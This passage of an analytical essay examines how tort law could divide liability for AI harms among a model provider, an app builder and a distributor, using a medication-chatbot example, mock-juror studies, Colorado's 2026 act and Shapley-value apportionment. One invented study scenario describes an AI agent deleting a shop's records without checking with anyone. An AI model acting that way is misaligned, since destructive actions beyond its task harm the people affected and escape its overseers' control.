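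They conclude that neither rule is always better for safety when companies may be unable to pay. For the largest model providers, joint and several liability probably gives the stronger incentive, because they can pay most injury awards. The domino effect matters more for small providers. It depends on the economic model's assumptions about insolvency, and it disappears if one company's risk of insolvency is independent of the other's.

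### Settling with one company

Most claims settle, so a rule's effect on settlement may matter more than its effect at trial. Kornhauser and Revesz give the example of a USD 100 claim against two equally careless companies, where the victim has a 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability, the claim is worth USD 50 on average. Under joint and several liability, winning against either company lets the victim collect the full USD 100. If the two outcomes are independent, the victim has a 75% chance of winning against at least one company, so the claim is worth USD 75 on average.

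That extra value makes settlement harder. A settlement with one company reduces what the other might have to pay, so part of the benefit goes to the company that refuses to settle. When going to court is cheap, no pair of offers satisfies the victim and both companies.

Joint and several liability instead encourages settlement when the victim would either win against both companies or lose against both, at least when litigation costs are low. Suppose the victim has a 50% chance of winning USD 100, so the claim is worth USD 50. If the victim settles with one company for USD 10, they still have a 50% chance of collecting the remaining USD 90 from the other, so the claim is now worth USD 55.

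In the medication case, the claims against P and B share important facts, such as what the chatbot recommended and whether the user took that dose, but the claim against D depends largely on a separate defence, Section 230. D might therefore be harder to settle with than P. B's insolvency weakens all these predictions, though, because the choice of rule stops affecting whether the parties settle when one defendant has very little money.

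A court must also decide how one company's settlement affects the claim against the others. Suppose D settles for 60, a third of its share, and the user then wins against P under joint and several liability. Some courts deduct the amount D paid, so P owes 840. Others deduct D's full share of 180, so P owes 720 and the user collects 780 in total. The first method shifts the loss from a low settlement to P, particularly if the settlement also protects D from recourse. The second leaves that loss with the user.

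### The objection about deep pockets

The main objection to joint and several liability is that it encourages victims to pursue the richest company, however small its fault. The standard example is *Walt Disney World v. Wood*, which Florida's Supreme Court decided in 1987. A woman was hurt when her fiancé drove into her on a Disney racing attraction. The jury put 14% of the fault on her, 85% on him and 1% on Disney, but Disney had to pay 86% of the damages.

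Kornhauser and Revesz show that joint and several liability can burden the less careless company even if every company is solvent. Suppose the first company has 25% of the fault and the second has 75%, and the victim has an independent 50% chance of winning against each. For a loss of USD 100, the first company expects to pay USD 31.25 and the second USD 43.75 (the survey prints 42.75, an arithmetic error). The second company has three times the fault but expects to pay only 1.4 times as much, because the victim might win against the first company alone and collect the full loss from it.

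Some people who raise this objection also claim that juries are biased against rich companies. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans that found no support for the simple version of this claim. The jurors she studied held companies to a higher standard than individuals, but they were also more suspicious of injured people.

The best reply is that a percentage of fault compares how careless the wrongdoers were and doesn't measure how much of the injury each caused. California's Supreme Court gave this reason for keeping joint and several liability in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978). If checking the app would have prevented the harm, D was a cause of the whole injury, even though it was less careless than B. Somebody has to bear the 450 that B doesn't pay, and it is hard to see why it should be the user, the only one who did nothing wrong.

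This reply is weaker in a case like *Wood*, where the victim was fourteen times as much at fault as the company that paid. Reallocation partly solves that problem, because a careless victim bears some of the share that can't be collected. It doesn't help a company with 1% of the fault if the victim is blameless and nobody else can pay.

Kornhauser and Revesz find that even under joint and several liability, the victim usually shares the risk of insolvency with the solvent companies, and over a wide range of cases bears all of it. The user might win against B but lose against P and D, and would then collect nothing from P or D under any of these rules. Even a user with a good claim against P might accept a low settlement because of that risk.

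Nguyen and colleagues suggest that states that have abandoned joint and several liability restore it only for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They suggest this partly because their mock jurors often moved the AI system's share of the blame onto the victim. In the worked case, this exception would apply most clearly to B, which has no money. The user would still collect only 450 unless the exception also covered careless model providers and platforms.

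P and D can do more than the user to guard against B's insolvency. Someone downloading a medication app has no practical way to find out whether its maker could pay for a serious injury. P, however, can require proof of insurance before it lets B use the model for medical advice, and D can require the same before listing a medical app. Checking every customer would be expensive for a company with thousands of them, but checking only those that offer medical products would cost much less.

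## Dividing the cost by fault

After the user is paid, P, B and D still have to settle how much of the 900 each finally bears. American courts usually divide it by relative fault, with a judge or jury assigning each company a percentage of the total carelessness. The shares assumed so far, 30% for P, 50% for B and 20% for D, come to 270, 450 and 180. Setting the percentages based on what each company did is much harder than calculating these amounts.

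### From conduct to percentages

The American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment lists two factors for judges and juries to weigh. One is the nature of each party's conduct, including whether the party knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal link between that conduct and the injury.

The causal link can be stronger or weaker, whereas the but-for test has a yes-or-no answer. The link's strength depends on how directly the conduct led to the injury, when it happened, and whether the conduct made that kind of injury more likely. A jury in the worked case might reason as follows.

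| | P | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Kept its test results to itself | Removed a warning and did not check doses | Listed the app without the required documents and ignored two complaints |
| Awareness of the risk | High, because its own tests showed dosing errors | Medium, because it knew people would follow the doses but had not seen the tests | Some, because of the complaints |
| Causal link | Moderate, because B might have ignored the results | Strong, because a check would have caught the wrong dose | Weaker, because the user might have found the app elsewhere |
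| Share of fault | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Amount | 270 | 450 | 180 |

Another jury could accept every entry in the first three rows and still assign shares of 40%, 45% and 15%. P would then bear EUR 360,000 instead of EUR 270,000, because each percentage point is worth EUR 9,000.

A more systematic jury might score each company from 1 to 5 on conduct and on causal link. Suppose it gives P 5 and 3, B 4 and 5, and D 3 and 2. If it adds the two scores, D has 23% of the total and bears about 205. If it multiplies the same scores, D has 15% and bears about 132. The law doesn't require either method, or any formula. The restatement describes the task as assigning shares of responsibility, partly because different kinds of conduct have no common unit. That wording also covers a company that is liable for a defective product without having been careless, but weighing a defect against another company's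 carelessness is still no easier.

Counting awareness against a company can give companies a reason not to look for problems. P's tests found dosing errors, so the other companies can prove that it knew about them. A model provider that never tested for dosing errors might look less blameworthy. Similarly, part of D's fault is that it broke its own rules, and a platform without rules for medical apps could not be faulted for that. Failing to test, or listing medical apps without any checks, can itself be careless, which weakens the incentive to look away. But some of that incentive remains, because it is probably easier to blame a company for ignoring a document than for never having written one.

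### How consistently people assign fault

The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues offers some evidence on how ordinary people do this in AI cases. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and all 199 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, each involving a loss of USD 100,000:

- A scammer used a fan's fake recordings of an influencer's voice to stage a kidnapping.
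- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast.
- An AI system leaked an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded to it.
- An AI agent deleted a shop's records while fixing a neighbour's website.

Participants first learned a simplified negligence test covering lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeability. They then divided the fault in three phases. In the first, they could assign fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the user and the system itself. Before the second, they learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and before the third, they learned how their percentages would turn into payments.

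The participants also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each person or company had helped cause the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. The researchers used the answers to rank the parties. For example, a company that accidentally caused a harm it should and could have prevented ranked above one that could have prevented the harm but hadn't helped cause it and had no obligation to prevent it.

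In the second phase, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% if the shares had been in random order. When a participant gave two parties identical answers, the two shares were within ten points only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. Some of that spread may be reasonable, since yes-or-no answers can't capture how careless a party was. Still, participants' rankings followed their reasons much more closely than their percentages did.

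Ranking the parties by fault doesn't determine how much each one owes. If B ranks above P and P above D, the shares could be 40% for B, 35% for P and 25% for D, and B would bear 360. They could also be 85%, 10% and 5%, and B would bear 765.

### When jurors blame the AI system

Of the 190 participants whose answers passed a comprehension check in both cases, 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one of them. This was more common in the cases where the deploying company had contributed to the harm. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to the agent that deleted the files, because it hadn't checked with anyone first. Another gave the system a smaller share because it could only do what its deployer allowed.

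Once the participants could no longer blame the system, they had to reassign its share. In the leaked novel case, three of them had first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One moved the system's 15% to the deployer. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, which gave the victim 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%. The third cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the victim's compensation falls in proportion to their own fault, that last change would reduce it from USD 90,000 to USD 75,000.

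Whether blame has shifted unfairly depends on where it should have gone. If the deployer should take over the system's entire share, blame shifted unfairly in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system (73%), because part of that share went to the victim or the user. If everyone else's share should grow in proportion, blame shifted unfairly in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

The argument for making the deployer absorb it all relies on an analogy with employees, whose fault American law adds to their employer's. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the combined 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for owing the whole loss. The proportional method matches how American courts usually treat the share of someone who can't pay. The 27% figure is better evidence of bias against victims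 and users, because the 73% also includes people who only scaled up everyone's share.

This matters for companies too. Suppose a jury assigns 25% of the fault to P, 40% to B, 15% to D and 20% to the chatbot itself. The next table shows what each company bears once the chatbot's share is reassigned.

| Where the chatbot's 20% goes | P | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| To B, which offered the chatbot | 225 | 540 | 135 |
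| To P, which trained the model | 405 | 360 | 135 |
| To all three in proportion | 281 | 450 | 169 |

The employee analogy favours making B bear it, because B put the chatbot to work. Perhaps P should still bear part of it, since the errors came from its training.

In all four of the experiment's cases, a single company had both developed and deployed the AI system, and no distributor was involved. So the experiment did not test how jurors would split fault between a developer and a distributor, or between a model provider and an app builder. The closest evidence that Nguyen and colleagues cite is a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and others, in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

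### Whether liability thresholds distort the percentages

Some participants also learned one of four threshold rules. Under the first, the deployer owed the whole recoverable loss if it had any fault, and under the second, only if it had at least 51% of the fault. The third denied the victim compensation if the victim had any fault, and the fourth only if the victim had at least 50%. Nguyen and colleagues expected jurors to adjust their percentages to help the victim.

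Any effect was small. Across the four rules, verdicts ended up on the side that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more often than under rules without a threshold (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who hadn't learned about one.

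The few participants who did cross the threshold often chose a number right at it. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, relying on an assurance about data safety that was not in the case description. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated an earlier explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault in order to make an AI company pay. That seems right for a company that did nothing wrong, but it is less certain for one near the 51% line, where the estimated effect was 6.8 points, with an interval from slightly below zero to almost 15. The participants also decided alone, while real jurors deliberate. Older work, including Best and Donohue's finding about real verdicts, gives some reason for caution too. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Diamond and Casper (1992), which found that telling jurors about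 the consequences of a verdict can affect their decisions. The experiment was about the tripling of damages in antitrust cases, so it is only indirect evidence about fault percentages.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Legislators can also give instructions on dividing fault in a particular kind of case, as the Colorado General Assembly did in May 2026 for discrimination by automated decision tools. Section 6-1-1707 of Senate Bill 26-189 applies to discrimination claims under state law when such a tool materially influenced a decision, meaning its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. The section takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions made from that date.

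Suppose a vendor sells an employer software that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant proves discrimination and wins USD 100,000, and the court finds the vendor 40% at fault and the employer 60%. Under the rule of relative fault, the vendor's share is USD 40,000 and the employer's is USD 60,000.

The section doesn't list the factors that make up relative fault, so courts will presumably use general ones such as awareness of the risk. The act's other duties should produce evidence of fault. A vendor must tell its customers about the tool's known limitations and inappropriate uses, and both companies must keep records for at least three years. But a company can't defend itself against a discrimination claim just by showing that it complied with the act.

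The applicant has some protection against the blame shift that Nguyen and colleagues observed, because the section gives courts no new power to assign part of the liability to the person suing.

#### Joint and several liability

The Colorado act doesn't create joint and several liability, but it leaves it in place where existing law permits it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reads the act more broadly, as ruling out joint and several liability. If the vendor in the example went bankrupt, other Colorado law would determine whether the employer had to cover the unpaid USD 40,000.

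#### Use outside the intended purpose

A developer is liable under the section only if the customer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a developer sold its software only for ranking applicants and an employer used it to choose which staff to promote, the developer would owe nothing and the employer would be responsible for the whole claim. Any one item on the list is enough to meet this condition, so a clause forbidding a use would not protect a developer whose advertising recommended it.

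Goodwin expects developers to define intended uses more clearly in their contracts as a result. That should help customers, unless the definitions are so narrow that they exclude ordinary use. Goodwin also expects both sides to do more testing, since each will want to show that it took reasonable care.

#### The ban on indemnities

The vendor and the employer can't use a contract to pass on the cost of their own discrimination. A clause requiring the employer to cover the vendor's USD 40,000, or the vendor to cover the employer's USD 60,000, would be void. Goodwin describes the act as voiding indemnification clauses, but the ban doesn't affect other terms in the contract, and either company can still insure itself. The ban also doesn't stop a vendor from relying on an indemnity when the customer used the tool outside its intended purpose, as long as the vendor had supplied the required documentation.

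#### Longer supply chains

The act divides fault between "developers" and "deployers", which is simple when only two companies are involved. A company that makes a component counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the component for such a tool, but not if another company built the component into the tool without the maker's actual knowledge. The maker of a general language model could therefore be left out of the division even though a reseller of the finished software is included. The section doesn't specify what happens to the fault of a company that fits neither definition.

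The attorney general's draft rules add a category called "midstream developer", a company that builds someone else's decision tool into its own product and supplies that product to others. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, such a company would have to obtain the original developer's documentation and make it available to its own customers. The attorney general also asked for comments on how to divide responsibility between a deployer and an outside vendor that runs the tool for it. The rules cover duties and disclosure, not damages, but a company that failed to pass on a known limitation would probably find it harder to argue for a small share of fault.

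The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a hearing for 26 October. Business groups wanted more time. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, requested at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. That would not help a company in a discrimination suit, because the claimant decides whether to bring it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported that the start date was still 1 January as of 20 November.

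#### The rule applied to the medication chatbot

The injured user isn't claiming discrimination, so the section doesn't apply to the worked case. If injury claims followed the same model, its purpose test would matter most to P. P would owe nothing if its terms had banned medical uses and it had never marketed the model for them, even though it knew about the dosing errors. If the court then kept B and D's ratio of 5 to 2, B would bear 643 and D 257.

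The argument for such a rule is that a supplier can't test for every use its customers might invent, and might refuse to sell to them if it were liable for all of them. This is persuasive for software with a single purpose, such as ranking job applicants, but weaker for a general model, whose maker expects customers to find new uses and can easily ban the risky ones in its terms. P had even tested for the use that caused the injury.

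### Grading fault by design choices

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, argues that an AI system's output always results from a series of human decisions. He proposes that courts trace those decisions and grade each party's responsibility by how specific its choices were to the harmful output and how foreseeable the harm was.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Someone who makes a die that can only land on one face has chosen the result, but the maker of a fair die has chosen only the odds. The second maker's responsibility for a particular roll therefore depends on what harm they could foresee and whether they warned people. A model provider chooses the process that makes some answers more likely than others, though it doesn't choose any particular answer.

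He divides the decisions into five layers. The first two, the choice of objective and the training, belong to P in the worked case, so the next table combines them.

| Layer | Typical decisions | In the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and training | What the model optimises for, its data and later corrections | P supplied a model that it knew made dosing errors |
| Deployment | The application, audience, warnings and safeguards | B chose medicines, removed the warning and did not check doses |
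| Use | Prompts and instructions | The user asked an ordinary question |
| Care after release | Watching for harm and responding to it | D ignored two complaints |

It is unclear where D fits, because Hilbert doesn't include distribution platforms among the parties. D's medical listing is closer to deployment, since he counts claims about a product's suitability as part of deployment.

For each party, a court would then ask whether the decision was attributable to it, whether the decision caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility follows from those answers. Hilbert relies on ordinary comparative fault to set the shares, so his proposal organises the evidence but leaves the judgment to the jury.

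The proposal handles some of the facts well. Hilbert gives the example of a health chatbot that answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. He attributes this to the model's tendency to invent facts and to the decision to deploy it for a high-risk purpose. He also suggests that a developer should bear less responsibility when another company removes its safeguards, as B did with the warning. Unlike the Colorado rule, his test would not release P merely because its terms banned medical uses, since P could foresee the harm.

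Ranking the companies by specificity and by awareness can give different results. B's choices were the most specific to this injury, which puts B first. But Hilbert also grades parties by what they knew or should have known, on a scale from negligence through recklessness to intent, and P knew the most.

Suppose a court gives one point for negligence and two for recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. P scores two. If B removed the warning without considering why it was there, and nobody at D had read the complaints, B and D score one each. P then bears 450, and B and D bear 225 each. If an email showed that B understood the warning's purpose, B would also score two, so P and B would bear 360 each and D would bear 180. These weights are invented because Hilbert doesn't provide any. He also doesn't explain whether specificity or knowledge should count for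 more.

#### A burden of proof modelled on Superfund

Because each company's contribution is hard to prove, Hilbert suggests borrowing from Superfund, the 1980 American law on cleaning up toxic waste sites. As he describes it, each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. American courts generally go further and can hold a polluter liable for the entire cleanup cost unless it proves there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

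Two railway companies met that burden in *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), which Hilbert cites. They had leased land to a chemical distributor that polluted a larger site. The trial judge multiplied the railways' share of the land (19%), the share of the distributor's years in business that the lease covered (45%) and the share of the contamination that came from the relevant chemicals (two-thirds). The judge raised the result from about 6% to 9% to allow for error, and the Supreme Court accepted that figure.

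P, B and D have nothing similar to measure, because the injury came from a single wrong dose. Under the rule as courts apply it, each would probably owe the user the whole 900, as under joint and several liability. Under Hilbert's milder version, each would owe only its share, but he doesn't explain how a court should set that share if nobody can prove it.

Shifting the burden would still be useful, because the companies have the evidence and the user doesn't. B would have an incentive to obtain P's test results to reduce its share, and P would have an incentive to produce records showing that its warning appeared by default until B removed it. Hilbert also proposes presuming that an AI system is defective if it causes a foreseeable kind of harm. A company could rebut this presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

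The burden would work less well if B were bankrupt. There might be nobody left to argue B's side, and P and D would each benefit from blaming B, at least where they owe the user only their own shares.

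## Dividing the cost by causation: equal shares, marginal contributions and the Shapley value

A jury that divides the loss by fault weighs how badly each company behaved. A court could instead divide it by how much of the loss each company's carelessness caused, but that is difficult to measure here because the harm is indivisible. The simplest response is to split the 900 equally among the companies.

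### Equal shares

With equal shares, P, B and D bear 300 each. This rule requires only a list of who is liable, and it is now used mainly as a fallback. Under section 426 of Germany's Civil Code, people who owe the same debt share it equally unless another rule applies, but in injury cases German courts normally divide the cost by causation and fault. Bruno Deffains describes French law in a preface to *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), by the economists Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez. Parties at fault share the cost according to the seriousness of their fault and its causal role. Parties liable without fault share it by causal role alone, or equally if nobody can determine that role. The rule for parties liable without fault could matter under the EU directive, where P and B may be liable even if they were not careless.

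The European Group on Tort Law's principles also presume equal shares when several activities may have contributed to the damage but it is certain that none of them caused all of it or any identifiable part, as Ferey and Dehez note in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016). American law rarely divides liability equally among the parties. When one party can't pay, Nguyen and colleagues have seen its share split equally only where liability itself is divided equally, and they cite Texas for this.

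The problem with equal shares is that they depend on how the companies are organised. Suppose B had put its design team and its operations into two subsidiaries, and a court held both liable. Each of the four companies would then owe 225. P and D would save 75 each, and B's owners would pay 450 instead of 300, although nothing about the chatbot or the injury had changed. If P and B merged, they would pay 450 together instead of 600. The rule therefore favours mergers and gives every defendant a reason to bring in more defendants, however small their role.

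Equal shares also work badly when only one company caused the harm and nobody can tell which. Suppose B's app sent each question to one of two rival models, and the logs don't show which one produced the dose. An equal split between the two model providers would charge half of their combined share to a company that had nothing to do with the injury. If B had sent 80% of its questions to one of the models, an 80 to 20 split would usually be more accurate. Deffains points out that American courts have similarly divided liability among makers of identical harmful products by market share.

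### What each group would have caused

To improve on equal shares, a court needs to know what would have happened if only some of the companies had been careless. Ferey and Dehez define a group's potential damage as the loss its members would have caused if everyone else had acted properly. Three companies can form seven groups. The next table adds the necessary assumptions to the worked case.

| Careless companies | Potential damage | Assumption |
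|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | B's drug-table check catches nearly every wrong dose |
| B | 240 | P passes on its test results, so B blocks the worst questions but checks nothing else |
| D | 0 | The app is safe, so listing it without documents does no harm |
| P and B | 720 | D refuses the app, but the user probably finds it elsewhere |
| P and D | 60 | B's check works, so D's listing adds nothing |
| B and D | 360 | As with B alone, but the medical listing makes the user more trusting |
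| P, B and D | 900 | What actually happened |

Only the last figure is an actual loss, and the other six are expected losses. The 720, for example, reflects an 80% chance that this user would have suffered the same injury if D had turned the app away. Ferey and Dehez suggest using expected losses in the same way for asbestos cases, in which several firms' products added to the risk of one disease and nobody can observe what would have happened without one of them.

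### Removing one company at a time

The next step is to calculate, for each company, how much smaller the loss would have been if that company alone had been careful. Economists call this difference the company's marginal contribution, and it expresses the but-for test in money.

- Without P's carelessness the loss is 360, so P's contribution is 540.
- Without B's it is 60, so B's contribution is 840.
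- Without D's it is 720, so D's contribution is 180.

These add up to 1,560, far more than the user lost. The excess comes from losses that occur only when more than one company is careless. P alone would have caused 60 and B alone 240, but together they would have caused 720. The extra 420 disappears if either of them takes care, so the method charges it to both. Marginal contributions add up to the harm only if the risks are additive, as van Velthoven and van Wijck explain in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* (2009). Here that would require P and B to cause 300 together.

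A court could charge the three amounts in full. Miceli and Segerson propose this, and Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, adds that the state could collect the surplus as a fine. In the worked case the user would receive 900 and the state 660, which ordinary injury suits don't allow.

The alternative is to reduce the contributions so that they total 900. Scaling them all by the same factor gives about 312 for P, 485 for B and 104 for D. Ferey and Dehez also consider subtracting the same amount from each, which here is 220. P would then bear 320 and B 620, while D would receive 40 even though it listed the app without its documents.

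Scaling avoids that absurdity but not a more serious problem. If P's carelessness and B's carelessness were each enough to cause the whole injury, removing only one of them would not have reduced the harm. Every marginal contribution is then zero, so scaling cannot divide the cost.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way of dividing what a group produces together. It can be applied to liability by supposing that the companies become careless one after another and assigning each the damage it adds. That amount depends on the order, so each company's share, called its Shapley value, is the average over all possible orders, of which there are six for three companies.

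| Order of joining | P adds | B adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, B, D | 60 | 660 | 180 |
| P, D, B | 60 | 840 | 0 |
| B, P, D | 480 | 240 | 180 |
| B, D, P | 540 | 240 | 120 |
| D, P, B | 60 | 840 | 0 |
| D, B, P | 540 | 360 | 0 |
| Average | 290 | 530 | 80 |

In the top row, P joins first and adds the 60 it would have caused alone. B then raises the total to 720, adding 660, and D raises it to 900, adding 180. Every row adds up to 900, so the averages do too. The orders are only a device for calculating, so it makes no difference that P released its model before B built the app.

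The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is company i's share, n is the number of companies, and v(S) is the potential damage of a group S. The sum runs over every group S without company i, including the empty group, and s is the number of companies in S. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the companies in S come before company i. The second bracket is what company i adds to the group. For P the fractions are one third for joining first, one sixth for joining after B alone, one sixth for joining after D alone, and one third for joining last. Its share is 60/3 + 480/6 + 60/6 + 540/3, which is 290.

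Many other averages are possible. The case for this one is that Shapley proved it to be the only rule with four properties, each of which Ferey and Dehez connect with a legal principle:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole loss, so the victim receives full compensation and no more.
- Null player: a company that adds nothing to any group pays nothing, because it caused nothing.
- Symmetry: two companies that add the same amount to every group pay the same.
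- Additivity: if there are two separate losses, dividing them together gives the same totals as dividing each one and adding up the shares.

Additivity is the least obvious of the Shapley value's axioms. If the chatbot injured two users, additivity means that no company could gain from having one trial instead of two.

### When one company would have been enough

Suppose removing any one of the three failures would have prevented the injury entirely. Each company then adds 900 when it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so each pays 300. Equal shares are therefore the right causal division when the harm required every company's failure, as well as a fallback when nobody knows how much each contributed.

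Now suppose that either P's or B's carelessness alone would have caused the full 900, and that D's made no difference. Lawyers call such harm overdetermined, and neither P nor B would be liable under a literal but-for test. In the Shapley calculation, whichever of the two joins first adds 900 and the other adds nothing. Each joins before the other in half of the possible orders, so P and B pay 450 each and D pays nothing.

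Ferey and Dehez explain that the but-for test compares the full set of wrongdoers with the full set minus one, and a company can make no difference there while making a large one in a smaller group. Legal scholars had already developed the NESS test to deal with this, under which something counts as a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set". B's carelessness qualifies because B by itself is a sufficient set. But NESS only identifies the causes, whereas the Shapley value also gives each one a share of the cost.

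In their example, three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, where 75 units are lethal. One firm pours in 50 units and the other two 30 each, so the big polluter's chemicals plus either small firm's are enough to kill the fish. The but-for test would make the big polluter pay for everything, because only its chemicals were necessary for the harm. Under the Shapley value, it would pay two thirds and each small firm a sixth.

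Shapley shares can be negative. In *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021), Lando and Schweizer imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug that would kill the patient and a nurse who carelessly forgets to give it. The patient survives but suffers a setback because the illness goes untreated. If death is a loss of 10 and the setback a loss of 1, the doctor's Shapley value is 5 and the nurse's is −4, because on average her mistake reduced the loss. Since a court wouldn't pay the nurse for forgetting, Lando and Schweizer set negative shares to zero, which leaves the doctor liable for the whole loss of 1. Under the NESS test, which applies only to the setback that actually occurred, the nurse is liable for all of it.

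### How far a wrong estimate moves the shares

The Shapley shares are only as accurate as the estimates of potential damages. Suppose the chance that the user would have found the app without D was 60%, not 80%, so that P and B together would have caused 540 instead of 720. The shares become 260 for P, 500 for B and 140 for D, so changing this one estimate raises D's share by three quarters.

The averaging also dampens mistakes. When the estimate fell by 180, D's share rose by 60 and the other two fell by 30 each. With three companies, an error in any one of the six estimated figures moves a share by at most a third of the error. Removing one company at a time offers less protection, because an error in the figure for P and B changes D's contribution by the full amount. Under either method, several errors in the same direction can still add up, and a small share such as D's will always be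 the most exposed relative to its size.

### Which divisions a court could defend

A court may not want a single formula. In *How to Share Joint Liability* (2013), Dehez and Ferey use the same potential damages to set out a looser standard for identifying judgments that nobody could reasonably object to. Each company, and each group of companies, should pay at least the damage it would have caused alone and no more than the damage it added to what the others would have caused. Game theorists call the set of divisions that meet these conditions the core.

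In the worked case, P must bear between 60 and 540, B between 240 and 840, and D between 0 and 180. With three companies, any division that keeps each company within its limits also keeps every pair within theirs. The next table applies the individual limits to the divisions calculated so far.

| Division | P | B | D | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 300 | 300 | 300 | No: D pays more than 180 |
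| Fault shares of 30%, 50% and 20% | 270 | 450 | 180 | Yes, but D pays the most it can |
| Points for knowledge of the risk (2, 1, 1) | 450 | 225 | 225 | No: B pays too little and D too much |
| Scaled marginal contributions | 312 | 485 | 104 | Yes |
| Shapley value | 290 | 530 | 80 | Yes |

Checking a jury's percentages against these limits may be the most practical use of the theory, since even a judge who would never let a formula decide the case could do it. Here, any share above 20% for D would need a second look. The limits depend on the same estimates, though. If P and B alone would have caused only 540, D's upper limit would rise to 360 and even equal shares would become acceptable.

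No division passes the check when harm is overdetermined. If P and B would each have caused the full harm of 900 alone, each should pay at least 900, but their payments must total 900. The core is then empty, although the Shapley value still assigns 450 to each.

### Adding fault back in

The plain Shapley value ignores blame. P knew about the dosing errors and kept quiet, but its share is the same as it would be for an honest oversight with the same effect. This is the most serious objection for anyone who thinks liability should reflect wrongdoing. Even the symmetry property is attractive only if the companies don't differ in some other way that should count, a point Ferey and Dehez quote from the economist Peyton Young.

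Their remedy is to give the companies weights. The 900 can be split into layers, according to which companies had to be careless for that part of the expected loss to arise. P alone accounts for 60 and B alone for 240. Together they would have caused 720, so the other 420 required both. By the same subtraction, 120 required both B and D, and the last 60 required all three. The Shapley value divides each layer equally among the companies it required, while a weighted Shapley value divides it in proportion to their weights.

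The next table uses the previous section's points for knowledge of the risk: two for P and one each for B and D.

| Whose carelessness the layer needed | Amount | Equal weights (P / B / D) | Weights 2, 1, 1 (P / B / D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 60 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 0 |
| B | 240 | 0 / 240 / 0 | 0 / 240 / 0 |
| P and B | 420 | 210 / 210 / 0 | 280 / 140 / 0 |
| B and D | 120 | 0 / 60 / 60 | 0 / 60 / 60 |
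| P, B and D | 60 | 20 / 20 / 20 | 30 / 15 / 15 |
| Total | 900 | 290 / 530 / 80 | 370 / 455 / 75 |

P pays 80 more because of what it knew. But it can't end up paying for harm it had no part in, as D did when the points alone decided the split and it was charged 225. Dehez and Ferey show that weighted Shapley values always produce acceptable judgments. Conversely, any acceptable judgment implies some set of weights, whether or not the judge had any in mind.

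The weights should reflect conduct only. A jury's overall fault percentages already include the strength of each company's causal link, so using 30, 50 and 20 as weights would count causation twice.

#### Injuries that happen in stages

Ferey and Dehez developed this mainly for successive injuries, where one wrongdoer hurts the victim and a later one makes the injury worse. They argue that American law already works this way. Under section 26 of the American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment, a court first divides the damage into parts by causation, then divides each part by responsibility among those who caused it.

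In the restatement's example, a careless driver hits a guardrail, a defective door latch opens, and the passenger is thrown out. The driver alone pays for the injuries the passenger would have suffered if the door had stayed shut. The driver and the carmaker share liability for the additional injuries according to their percentages of responsibility. A single set of percentages for the entire loss could make the carmaker pay for injuries the latch did not cause.

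If damage occurs in three successive stages of d₁, d₂ and d₃, then under the unweighted formula the last wrongdoer pays a third of d₃, the middle one pays half of d₂ and a third of d₃, and the first pays the rest. Nobody pays for damage that happened before they were involved.

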